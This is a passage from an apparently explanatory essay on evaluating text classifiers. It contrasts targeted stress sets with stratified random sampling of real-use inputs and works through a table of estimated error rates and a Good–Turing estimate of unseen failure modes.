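Training on filtered or adversarially written data has also had mixed results. Reif and Schwartz cite two 2021 studies in which it did not reliably improve performance on other data. The 2026 results concern particular cues and fairly small language classifiers, so some stress sets may still predict performance in some kinds of use, but a team claiming this has to test it on data from that use.

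### What a stress set can do, and what sampling can add

A stress set can still refute a claim. Suppose a developer says that a classifier doesn't rely on negation. A few dozen well-controlled pairs are enough to show otherwise if removing the negation corrects the answer. The pairs don't need to be common in use, or typical, because the developer made no exception for unusual inputs.

A stress set can also efficiently show whether a known fault has returned. Suppose a fault caused errors on 60% of a certain kind of item before the developers fixed it. If the fault returns in full in a later version, the chance that the version gets ten independent items of this kind all right is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. Ten items are enough because the team knows which fault it is looking for, whereas showing that the overall error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 random inputs. The items have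 to stay out of the training data, or a new version might pass because it memorized them.

To make claims about failures in use, a team needs a random sample of inputs from that use, labelled by people who don't see the classifier's answers. The team can still use what it knows about cues to decide how to sample. Suppose a classifier has processed 100,000 inputs in a month, and a simple program finds the suspected cue in 4,000 of them. The team labels 1,000 random inputs from those 4,000 and 1,000 from the other 96,000.

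| Group | Inputs in the month | Labelled | Errors found | Estimated errors in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the cue | 4,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 360 |
| Without the cue | 96,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,920 |

The estimated error rate is 2,280 in 100,000, or 2.3%. Dividing the 110 errors by the 2,000 labelled inputs would give 5.5%, which is too high because the sample heavily overrepresents inputs with the cue. The classifier is more than four times as likely to err when the cue is present, so the suspicion was reasonable. But 84% of its errors occur on inputs without the cue, which the stress set does not cover.

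The team can then sort the 20 errors from the larger group into failure modes. If seven modes contain only one error each, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next such error will be of a new kind is 7/20, or about one in three. This time the estimate applies to inputs from real use, and it suggests that the team should label more of them before claiming to know how the classifier fails. The most useful additions to the stress set would probably be new examples of the failure modes found this way.

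The sample covers one month and one group of users. If the developers sell the classifier to another hospital or open it to another language, they need a new sample, because the frequency of each cue and the failure modes may change. The method is also impractical for very rare failures, since a limit of one in a million would require about three million labelled inputs without an error. If such a failure would be serious, developers have to search for it deliberately, although the search can't establish how often it will occur.
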